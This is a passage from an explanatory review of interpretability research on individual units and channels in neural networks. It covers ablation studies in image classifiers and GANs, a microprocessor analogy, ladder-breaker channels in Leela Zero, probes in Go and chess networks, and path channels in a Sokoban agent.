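Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They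 concluded that highly selective units may harm performance, and that studying such units to understand a network may be misleading.

The index undervalues some informative units. A unit that responds equally to five of ten classes and not to the others scores only 0.38, but it provides one bit of information about the class because it divides the classes in half. A unit that responds to only one of the ten provides 0.47 bits. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures this information directly, and got similar results.

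A more serious problem is that the correlation of −0.428 combines different layers. Removing units from early layers did more damage in all three networks, while selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional ones. Combining the layers can then reverse a relationship that holds within each of them, a statistical effect known as Simpson's paradox. For example:

| Unit | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed |
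|---|---:|---:|
| Early layer, A | 0.1 | 4 points |
| Early layer, B | 0.2 | 5 points |
| Late layer, C | 0.7 | 1 point |
| Late layer, D | 0.8 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, yet the rank correlation over all four units is −0.6.

In fully connected networks, Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked units across the whole network. When they ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, the more selective units mattered more, at least in networks with ReLUs. The choice of ranking method can't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately. They found that the negative relationship between selectivity and importance came mostly from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. The disagreement may instead come from the difference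 between removing single units and removing many, or from the kinds of network involved.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that memorise depend more on single directions. They shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images, so that the network could only memorise those labels, and then removed units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy on the training images after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to all the units, which disturbs directions as well as single units, had a similar effect. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect something the network is using.

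The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when channels were removed than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to removal correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914. This fits the distributed-representation view quite well, but spare copies could also make a network robust. Morcos and colleagues saw signs of such copies in networks trained with dropout. The dropout networks that had memorised shuffled labels stayed accurate until about as many units were removed as dropout had switched off during training, and then rapidly lost accuracy.

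Heavy dependence on individual units does not show that those units have intelligible roles. The networks trained on shuffled labels depended most on individual units, although their labels followed no pattern in which a unit could specialise.

### Damage to single classes

In their reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and colleagues accepted that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but argued that the average hides large losses in particular classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

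Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point. Chance can't explain drops this large, although it contributes to the largest of 365 class results. If removing a unit randomly changed the outcome, for better or worse, for eight of the 200 test photographs in each class, the typical change would be about 1.4 points and the largest drop in any class about 4.

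Removing groups of units reduced accuracy further. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class, then the next, and so on. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 percentage points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

They also found that the more selective a unit was, the worse the damage to its most affected class. They confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to the effect on overall accuracy. The two groups therefore disagree more about what "important" means than about the measurements. Selectivity is also an imperfect guide to which class will be damaged most. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class correctly identified the most damaged class 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still usually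 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units were special by rotating a layer's activations at random, removing one of the new directions, and rotating back. In both AlexNet and a residual network, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy more, but by so little that the researchers had to magnify the graph's scale a thousandfold to show the difference.

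Training affects how concentrated these roles are. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced how much removing any single unit could hurt accuracy on a class, and overall accuracy was about 2% lower. Removing single units from the layer before it did more damage than it had without dropout, so some of the specialisation may have moved there.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the analysis to VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a single class. For ski resorts, the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then tested groups of channels on new photographs, half of them ski resorts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

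| Channels removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 channels eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the network's advantage over guessing, and those 20 alone were almost enough to perform the task. The results were similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

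This is strong evidence that recognition of a class depends on a small group of channels within that layer, but also that those channels are not exclusive to one class. None of the four most important channels was a ski-resort detector. Each detected something that many places contain, and the channels that best matched a nameable concept tended to be important to many classes. The channels therefore look specialised for objects, while the code for scenes is distributed much as Hinton and colleagues described, with each scene using several units and each unit serving several scenes.

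Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, rather than the network, so that the network labelled it a bedroom. The changes were too small for a person to notice. Activation fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the channels that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the true and false classes.

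### Using a unit and needing it

All these experiments removed units from networks that had finished training. By then, the later layers had learned to get information about snow from the snow unit, so removing it took away an input they used. This doesn't show that the network needed to develop a snow unit, because with different training the later layers might have learned to get that information from a combination of units.

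Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the network learned. They added the average class selectivity of its units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

Training penalises class selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. If a network needs class-selective units, suppressing selectivity should make it less accurate. The researchers did not apply the penalty or reward to the output layer, because its units must be selective for the task.

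| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20-fold | changed by about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | reduced 5-fold | fell by 0.5% |
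| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10-fold | fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25% at a high setting. These networks therefore use class-selective units that they largely don't need. It is less certain that selectivity itself was limiting ResNet18's accuracy, since many kinds of penalty can improve accuracy on new images by making a network less likely to fit its training images too closely.

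Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had simply moved selectivity from single units to directions, which are combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. Near the output, then, a network can have class-selective directions without equally selective units, as the distributed view would predict.

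The experiment concerned selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share, such as curves or fur. The index also compares only averages, so a unit that responds to some cats and some dogs can score zero and still carry information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to edges at particular angles did more damage than removing less tuned ones. Leavitt and Morcos's results are strong evidence that image classifiers can work with little class selectivity, but they do not show whether the same is true of selectivity for simpler features.

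In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complain that researchers often make claims about single units that no experiment could refute. Their example is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which is too vague to test. Finding some selective neurons would be weak evidence for it, because those neurons might not be important. They suggest predicting instead that removing a curve-selective unit will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit.

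Zhou and colleagues' rotation test is close to the proposed test, but it compared units with random directions, which are unlikely to represent curves well. The proposed test also has a weakness, because its prediction would fail if the network relied on two interchangeable curve units.

### Adding and removing trees and doors

Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments on image generators as a good example of a testable claim. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training pushes the generator to produce images that the second network can't distinguish from photographs. The image doesn't exist until the generator has finished, so a unit inside the generator can't detect a tree in the image, but it may help cause one to appear there.

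In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for channels whose activation maps matched the areas where a given object appeared in the finished image. They then forced groups of these channels off (to zero) or on (to a fixed high value), and used a separate program to measure how much of the object was in the new image. A group's average causal effect on trees, for example, is the average area of trees with the group forced on, minus the average area with it forced off. They tested groups because they found objects tend to depend on more than one channel.

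Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a network that generates images of church scenes. In one layer of 512 channels, they set the 20 that best matched trees to zero, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. These channels clearly help produce trees and seem to have little other visible effect. But nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other channels must produce trees too.

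Forcing 20 door channels on at one spot on a building could add a door of a size and style that suited the building. The same change had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. The door channels therefore act more as a signal to add a door than as a specification of its appearance, and later layers either produce a suitable door or suppress it, depending on the surroundings. A description of these channels that left out the later layers would wrongly predict that forcing them on in the sky adds a door there.

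Some objects were harder to remove. In conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could remove most of the people, curtains and windows by setting 20 channels to zero, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs and a bedroom windows. Redundancy could also explain these results. In one layer of a living-room generator, for instance, they found 65 channels that matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave 45.

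Some units make a network's output worse, so removing them can improve it. Bau and colleagues looked through the images that most strongly activated each of 512 channels in an image generator and picked 20 channels that seemed to cause visible flaws. They measured the effect of removal on images that strongly activated these channels, using a standard score of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. Removing the 20 channels improved the score from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time.

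### The Donkey Kong transistor

Ablation results are hard to check in a neural network because nobody knows the true role of each unit. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

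Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A smaller number stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as ablation studies usually would, that a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong if removing it stops only that game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

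A general-purpose part could look specialised if only one of the games tested used it. For example, a transistor might carry a digit into the highest place when the chip adds two large numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds numbers that large as it starts up, only Donkey Kong will fail without the transistor, though a fourth game might need it too. The experiment correctly identifies which of the three games depend on the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor does.

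Jonas and Kording also got misleading results from recording. They found five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting that brightness. Combining recording with ablation therefore does not guarantee a correct conclusion, because a transistor could appear to be tuned to something and be necessary for a game without having the role that either result suggests.

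The comparison has limits, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge for the brain. A processor uses the same adder for many calculations, whereas an image classifier usually passes a photograph through each layer once, so a unit's role may be easier to relate to the photograph's content. Zhou and colleagues also tested their units on 365 classes instead of three games, and the classes that suffered most made sense given what the units responded to. A link between a snow unit and ski resorts is less likely to be a coincidence than one between a transistor and Donkey Kong. But the damaged classes still show only which of the tested tasks a unit affects.

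Jonas and Kording suggest a stricter standard: describing a part's inputs, outputs and workings accurately enough that an artificial replacement could do its job. Olah and colleagues came close to this with their hand-set curve units in InceptionV1. The ablation experiments on snow, beds and waterfalls did not include such a replacement.

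## Specialised channels in Go-playing and other game-playing networks

Game-playing networks are a good place to find out what individual channels do, because a researcher can add or remove a single stone on a Go board and know how a good player should respond. It is harder to change just one thing in a photograph, such as removing the snow. Probably the most detailed study of a Go network so far concerns a tactic that most beginners learn quickly.

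### Ladders and ladder breakers

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Roughly, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

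In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari and the defender adds a stone to it, which gives it two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the group in atari again, and the defender adds another stone. The stones form a diagonal staircase across the board to the edge, where the defender can no longer escape and loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the staircase's path, the group can connect to it and escape. The attacker should therefore continue a ladder only if there is no breaker, and a breaker may be far from the current move.

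### Fifty pairs of boards

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) investigates how the program Leela Zero reads ladders. The program is an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and learned by playing against itself. Its most capable network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each, or 10,240 combinations of block and channel. Du calls the blocks layers and numbers them from 0.

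The network's input is 18 maps of the board. Sixteen show where each player's stones were over the last eight time steps, and two show whose turn it is. None of them marks liberties or ladders. The input to KataGo, a stronger open-source program, includes information about both, so finding a ladder channel in KataGo would have been much less interesting.

Leela Zero has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and the value head gives a number between −1 (the current player will lose) and +1 (the current player will win). In a game, a search program uses both to explore many continuations before it chooses a move. Du studied only what the network computes in a single pass, without the search.

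The test set had 50 pairs of boards, each pair showing the start of a ladder with and without a breaker. Black was always the attacker and the player to move. For each board, Du recorded the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy head assigned to the move continuing the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. Leela Zero can therefore distinguish the two cases, at least for simple ladders.

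To find out which channels carry the difference, Du used activation patching. Some activations from the run with the breaker replaced those in the run without it. If L is the average log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 100% means the network treated the ladder as fully broken even though the board had no breaker.

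Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which lowers the probability of continuing the ladder from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Multiplying 0.799 by the difference between the two averages, −2.45, gives −1.958. Adding this to −0.925, the natural log of 39.7%, gives −2.883, and e to the power of −2.883 is 0.056. Channel 244 had the next largest effect, which was much smaller.

| Activations copied from the board with the breaker | Effect | Average log probability | Equivalent probability |
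|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | −1.310 | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | −2.883 | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

These percentages are not shares of a whole, so they can add up to more than 100%. If we measured the effect in probabilities instead of logarithms, for example, channel 118 would account for 94% of the drop and channel 244 for 35%. Channel 118 has by far the largest effect on either scale.

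The patch changes only 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, or one in every 256 activations in those layers. It is a fairer test than setting the channel to zero, because the new values come from a nearly identical board and so are like those the network normally receives. On these boards, then, Leela Zero's judgement of the ladder depends on one channel.

### No sign of search

The signal in channel 118 also appears almost as early as it can. Each block has two 3-by-3 convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per block in any direction. On one of the example boards, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and by layer 4 channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards.

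The same limit means that a breaker more than about ten points from the ladder move can't affect the network's activations at that move by layer 4. For the longest ladders, later layers would have to do part of the computation. Du used ladders of only two starting lengths because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ones much less well, so the study doesn't show how the network processes ladders of other lengths.

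A human player reads a ladder by imagining the moves one after another. Du wanted to know whether Leela Zero does something similar, and found a few channels whose activations resembled the ladder being played out, but these channels had no causal role in the network's decision. Anyone who had only recorded activations would very likely have picked them as the ladder channels, since they look much more like ladder reading than channel 118 does. Du concluded that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics for ladders instead of an internal search.

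### What channel 118 does not do

Channel 118 seems to register something about the position of the breaker stone, whether or not a ladder is heading towards it. Du found that moving one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder completely changed the network's choice of move but left the channel's activations nearly identical, so the channel is not a ladder detector. Later layers must combine its output with other evidence that there is a ladder, much as the later layers of the image generator determined whether a door made sense in a given place.

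A label can thus fit all the boards in an experiment and still be wrong. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found the same problem when they asked language models to explain why one move was better than another. In one chess example, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the good positions from the bad ones, but was also true of very similar ("nearby") positions in which the advantage had gone. The best of the eight language models they tested, using their method, scored only 29.6% on a measure of how well such explanations carry over to new positions. Press and Golubev also apply the method to Go, but they explain the moves and do not examine the networks that choose them. Nearby positions would be a good way to test a channel's label, and moving the black stone was such a test.

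Channel 118 also covers only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run, from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional network does not automatically treat a rotated board as the same position, so it has to learn each direction separately. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the project with Du, found what appear to be similar early indicators for the other three directions, so Leela Zero seems to have a separate breaker channel for each.

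Although the signal is concentrated in channel 118, the network builds it from many channels. Du traced its formation to 154 combinations of layer and channel (41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3), about 15% of all the combinations in those four layers. Patching through these alone had an effect of 31.5%, only about 40% of the 79.9% that channel 118 can achieve.

The path from the signal to the chosen move is also spread across many channels. In another experiment, Du patched each of the 256 channels at every layer. The effect was below 0.1% for 13 channels and between 0.1% and 1% for another 91, which Du takes as a sign that much of the network is not involved. But the other 152 channels, well over half, had an effect of at least 1%.

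Du also measured how much each layer contributes directly to the output, excluding its effects through other layers. Layers before the tenth contribute almost nothing directly, most of the middle ones contribute a little, and the later ones contribute more. A few late layers have the opposite effect, reducing the network's confidence in the ladder move when there is no breaker. About the first five layers still have a very large total effect, because later layers use what they compute.

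These results give some support to both sides of the argument about specialised units. The 154 combinations that feed channel 118 and the many channels that read from it fit with distributed representations. But the intermediate result itself is mostly in that one channel, although the network could have spread it over many. The experiments give little evidence about whether the channel's role is exclusive, since they tested it only on ladders. Other tactics may depend on it too, and a channel that responds to a stone in a certain position even without a ladder could well be useful for them.

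### Why information stays in its channel

Du could follow one channel through several layers only because the information stayed in it. Like the original residual networks for image recognition, Leela Zero applies a ReLU after each addition, so its channels form a privileged basis that the residual connections carry from block to block. To move an activation of 3 from channel 118 to channel 7, a block would have to add 3 to channel 7 and subtract 3 from channel 118. Information stays in its channel by default, so there is little pressure during training to move it.

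The ReLU also makes it easy to clear a channel. Without it, a block would have to subtract the channel's exact value at each position, such as 3 in one and 1.7 in another. With the ReLU, the block can subtract 10 everywhere, and every negative total becomes 0. Du reports that most channels keep the same role for many layers, if not throughout the network, but that some are reset partway through and take on a different one. The name "channel 118" therefore reliably refers to one thing only within a stated range of layers.

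To check how far the channels keep their meaning across layers, Du fed the activations after each layer into the policy head, which normally receives only the final layer's output. If information moved freely between channels, the result should have been nonsense. On two example boards, the points that stood out after layer 10 were already close to those rated highest in the final policy. But averaged over 50 boards from real games, the results didn't come very close to the final policy until after layer 30.

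The clearest case of a lasting role is channel 166, which looks like a map of the best moves. Du found it by examining the policy head's weights. The head combines the 256 channels into two maps, using the same weights at every point, then converts the maps into the 362 outputs with weights that mostly copy them. Channel 166 makes the largest positive contribution to one of the two maps. Even at layer 0, it is active only at empty points, where a move is possible, and at every later layer it resembles the final policy more closely than the average of all channels does.

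Channel 166 shares this role with channel 24, the largest contributor to the other map. By layer 39, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. Du didn't report removing either channel. Since both feed the move probabilities, removing one might do little damage, as with the redundant snow units.

### Passing at the top edge, winning in checkerboards

The row is missing because the network uses it for passing, which, unlike most moves, has no point on the board where the network can keep information about it. Du found that the policy head calculates the score for passing mainly from the top row of the shifted map, which the shift leaves free.

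This suggests that a channel may not detect the same thing everywhere. Its weights are the same at every point, but the network can presumably recognise the edge because the convolutions fill in zeros beyond it. The top row of a channel can then serve a different purpose from the rest, which a description that ignored position would miss.

In the network's weights, the unshifted map contributes weakly to the score for passing, and its third row from the bottom contributes the most. Du therefore predicted that a board with many attractive moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass. There is no sensible reason for this in Go, since rotating the board doesn't change the game. Du made up such a board and compared it with three rotated copies. The probabilities for ordinary moves were essentially the same on all four, but the probability of passing was about two to three times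 as high on the original. This is good evidence for the account of the policy head, because the result would otherwise have been very surprising.

The network represents who is winning in a different way. The value head combines the 256 channels into a single 19-by-19 map, calculates 256 numbers from that map and takes their weighted sum. Six of the weights are clearly positive, 49 are clearly negative and the other 201 are practically zero. The numbers with positive weights depend on the map in a checkerboard pattern, and those with negative weights depend on it in the same pattern shifted by one column. High map values on one set of points therefore suggest that the current player is winning, while high values on the neighbouring set suggest that the player is losing.

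No single point on this map, and no single channel, represents the value of the position. Du found that the channels contributed more evenly to the map than to the policy. One network can therefore contain both a channel that is nearly a finished list of good moves and an evaluation of the whole game that exists only as a pattern. Du could not explain why the pattern is a checkerboard. Researchers had previously attributed checkerboard patterns to kinds of layer that Leela Zero doesn't have.

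### Territory and the vocabulary of Go players

David Wu, who first developed KataGo according to Scientific American, described an older example in a comment on Du's post. Some years earlier, he had trained a smaller, simpler Go network only to predict the next move in games between humans, not the score or the winner. When he displayed its activations, he saw a channel with a map that any Go player would recognise as an estimate of which areas would belong to each player.

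The map makes sense as a by-product of predicting moves, because good players rarely play in an area that is already settled. But the evidence is a set of pictures that looked right to an expert, which shows at most that the channels are selective. Channels that look convincing can still be irrelevant, as Du found with the ones that seemed to play out ladders.

Wu also warned that a Go network may track a subtler concept than the one in the rulebook. For example, if a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a preparatory move before filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, and an expert would count three "fighting liberties". A channel that accurately tracked this more useful count would look unreliable to a researcher who compared it with the number of literal liberties.

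Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, avoided having to choose concepts themselves by taking them from human commentary. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated move by move, with 458,182 comments on the games played on full-size boards. They then trained probes to predict, from one layer's activations, whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. They probed a network trained to imitate human games and another, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play.

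Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment does not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
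| Ko | a capture that could repeat for ever | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | an enclosed empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, although the networks differ in design, training and strength. Some of the high scores may be less impressive than they look. For example, a probe could predict "fuseki" fairly well from the fact that the board is nearly empty. Some low scores reflect the commentators more than the networks, since commentators don't mention every eye.

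Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that check the board directly for walls, cuts, eyes and ladders. Probes for these patterns had average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 and did best in the early layers, while probes for the commentators' terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70 and did best in the later ones. The early-layer result is consistent with Leela Zero detecting ladder breakers within its first five layers. But each probe could use a whole layer, so the study can't show whether any single channel is responsible, and Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that the networks use the information the probes detected.

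### Why KataGo may miscount large rings

The best-known weakness of Go programs suggests that some internal count goes wrong. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a trained network that beats KataGo more than 97% of the time when KataGo is running at superhuman settings. The opponent builds a group of stones inside KataGo's territory, lets KataGo surround the group, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.

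Du suggested that the network might miscount the liberties of a large circular group, and proposed looking for the mechanism. Wu thinks it is more likely to miscount eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A network that processes the board in small neighbourhoods has to pass information about eyes from stone to stone along the group. Wu hypothesises that in a ring this information travels round and the network counts it more than once.

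If a group with a single eye forms a straight line with the eye at one end, a count of 1 travels along the line and stops at the other end. If the group forms a ring, the count travels both ways around it and reaches the far side from two directions. A network that adds the counts arriving from each side would get 2 there and classify the group as safe, even though it has only one eye. This shortcut would nearly always work in ordinary games, since large rings that aren't already safe are very rare.

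Wu prefers this explanation partly because of how the training data would shape each count. Groups with two, three or five eyes are all safe whatever surrounds them, so counting too many eyes leads to a confident mistake. A group with many liberties may still be in danger if it has no eyes and its enemies are strong, so overcounting liberties should produce less consistent errors. Wu also saw the same misjudgement in four independently trained Go programs.

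This remains a guess based on how the programs play, and no one seems to have traced the error to particular channels. It doesn't easily explain why, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports, a program built on a vision transformer has the same weakness, since a transformer can connect distant points directly without having to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer might still have learned to pass information that way, or the weakness might arise because self-play games hardly ever contain such rings. Further training against the original attack protected KataGo from it, but new versions of the attack then succeeded.

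If Wu is right, a channel that counts eyes would look specialised for that task on positions from normal games but would fail on rings. Its actual role would be something like counting eyes by a method that assumes no loops, which only unusual boards would distinguish from counting eyes in general.

### Heads and directions in chess

Researchers studying chess networks have mostly looked for directions in a layer, or for components larger than a single channel. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarises the first major study, in which McGrath and colleagues trained simple probes on AlphaZero's layers at successive stages of training. For example, the probes detected the bishop pair (having both bishops) most clearly in the middle to late layers and very late in training. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't have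 picked up the concept by imitation.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also reports that the same study was able to read concepts such as material advantage as directions. A direction suits material advantage because players calculate it as a weighted sum, with a rook worth more than a knight. There is no particular reason for a single unit to represent it.

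Networks trained on lists of moves, without a picture of the board, give similar results. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) studied one such network for chess and one for Othello, and found that probes applied after the sixth layer could accurately read many properties of the board. The probes read the residual stream, where the architecture gives individual coordinates no special status, so they show what the networks represent but do not identify any specialised units.

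The strongest evidence of specialised parts in chess networks concerns attention heads. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves its own selection of information between positions, so a head is much larger than a unit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examined the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a word. The study used hard puzzles that the network could solve, each with a single best line of at least three moves.

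Patching showed that activations on the squares of future moves strongly affected the choice of the first move. One head, number 12 in layer 12, carries information from the destination square of a later move in the best line to the destination square of the current move. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves and help work out the consequences of future moves. According to the online summary of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the network has a Lichess rating of over 2600 even without a search program. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the patching method to several sequences of moves, including alternatives to the best line.

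Look-ahead in chess networks is compatible with Du's failure to find any in Go. An attention head can link two squares at opposite ends of the board in one step, which a convolution can't do. The moves in a ladder are also unusually repetitive, so a shortcut such as checking for a stone on the diagonal works nearly as well as playing them out. Chess puzzles chosen for their difficulty are less likely to have a shortcut.

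Some heads appear to have much narrower roles. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* mentions work by Litman on a head whose distinctive role is to suppress aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a chess model with 5 million parameters.

### A Sokoban player's plans

The most thorough account of single channels in any game comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible, and planning helps. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a convolutional network that runs repeatedly and keeps a memory between steps. The memory has three layers of 32 channels, few enough for them to inspect all 96 by hand.

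The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store the plan, and called these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the plan is to push a box right when it reaches that square. Twenty path channels represent box movements, ten represent player movements, and 29 represent a mixture of directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight select the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

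To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The first group is larger, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

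This test measures only long-term memory. Erasing past information from the channels that select the next action has little effect, because those channels depend only on current information. In a second test, the researchers changed the activations of a group of channels to make the network take a different action, and compared the results with those of changes along directions that earlier probes had found.

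| Activations changed | Share of cases in which the action changed as intended |
|---|---:|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Direction from a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The channels that pass on the next action belong to the group that hardly mattered in the first test, but they control the output almost completely in the second. Player-movement channels score lower partly because they have no influence while the player is pushing a box, and the scores include those cases.

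More surprisingly, reading individual channels gave researchers better control of this network than the directions they had fitted with probes, even though a probe can combine any number of channels. A probe is trained to predict the plan, so it also gives weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect what the network does. A direction fitted for control instead of prediction might have worked even better than single channels.

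Few of these jobs are exclusive to one channel, however. Each direction has between three and six box-movement channels. Some of these represent moves at different times. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and only then does a short-term channel represent it. Others look more like duplicates. The detailed notes also list channels with mixed roles, such as one that represents some of the player's moves to the right and sometimes, less clearly, boxes moving up.

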